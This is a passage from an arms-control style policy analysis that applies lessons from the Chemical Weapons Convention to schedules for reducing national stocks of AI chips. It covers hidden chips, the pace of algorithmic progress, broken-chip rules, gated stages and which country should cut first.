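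Better methods more than make up for the chips a cheat loses over time. Hidden chips need electricity and eventually fail, and the cheat cannot easily replace them if inspectors control production. If a fifth of the original stock fails each year, a fifth is left after four years. With a g of 3, those remaining chips have about 16 times the effective capacity that the whole stock had at the start. At the same g, the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s would also have to fall, to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

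### Which devices could carry over

Unlike nerve agent, AI chips can be switched off. The Convention needed ten years largely because states had to build destruction plants. A data centre can shut down in a day, and inspectors can check that it stays off. Once the parties had agreed on a count of the chips, they could make the cuts in months, which would shorten the period in which one country is exposed to another. Each party could also make each cut in two steps, sealing its chips first and destroying them once the other side had sealed its share.

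Intermediate deadlines would be useful, but they would have to be closer together than the Convention's. Its last gap was three years, in which a g of 3 would multiply the value of every remaining chip by 27. Each deadline would need a limit on total holdings and an updated estimate of g. Governments would probably argue about that estimate, as delegations in Geneva could have argued about toxicity factors. A country that wanted gentle cuts would insist that g was 2 and offer 50 per cent a year, while a nervous rival would say it was 10 and demand 90 per cent. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would monitor medium-sized training runs and could provide some evidence by recording how much compute it took to reach a fixed test score, though the parties would still have to agree on the test.

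A levelling schedule would also need a rule for broken chips. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which stops owners from reporting chips as broken and then secretly repairing them. But the same rule would let a country meet its quota by destroying chips that no longer worked, much as a possessor state could get full credit for destroying decayed agent.

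Gated stages, in which no party starts the next stage until every party has finished the current one, are riskier for compute than for chemical weapons. A chemical stockpile does not become more dangerous while the parties wait, but with a g of 3, a year's delay triples the effective capacity of every chip still in use. A gate would therefore need a clear test for passing it, such as the share of chips accounted for, and the ban on production and large training runs would have to stay in force during the wait. The best place for a gate is before any chips are destroyed, when the parties most need to know whether the declarations are accurate.

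A country that keeps to the schedule would want protection like that in Article IV(10) of the 1990 agreement. The clause for compute should compare what each side has left, for the same reasons as with chemical weapons, and set a time limit on delays. It should also let the country on schedule keep its next batch of chips sealed and switched off instead of destroying them. That country would then have a reserve if its rival never caught up, and a single delay would not restart the race.

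The requirement that the largest holder start first is the hardest part of the principle to apply to AI chips. By 1990 the US government was already destroying its older chemical weapons, whereas no government is getting rid of its AI chips. The leader might still tolerate the first steps, because under the equal ceiling it would have 2.45 times as much computing power as the second country after one year and 1.35 times as much after three. It would lose its lead only in the fourth year, when it would be most tempted to stop. The followers would therefore need to open their sites, complete their declarations and halt production well before then, because they would not have to give up any chips until the fourth year.
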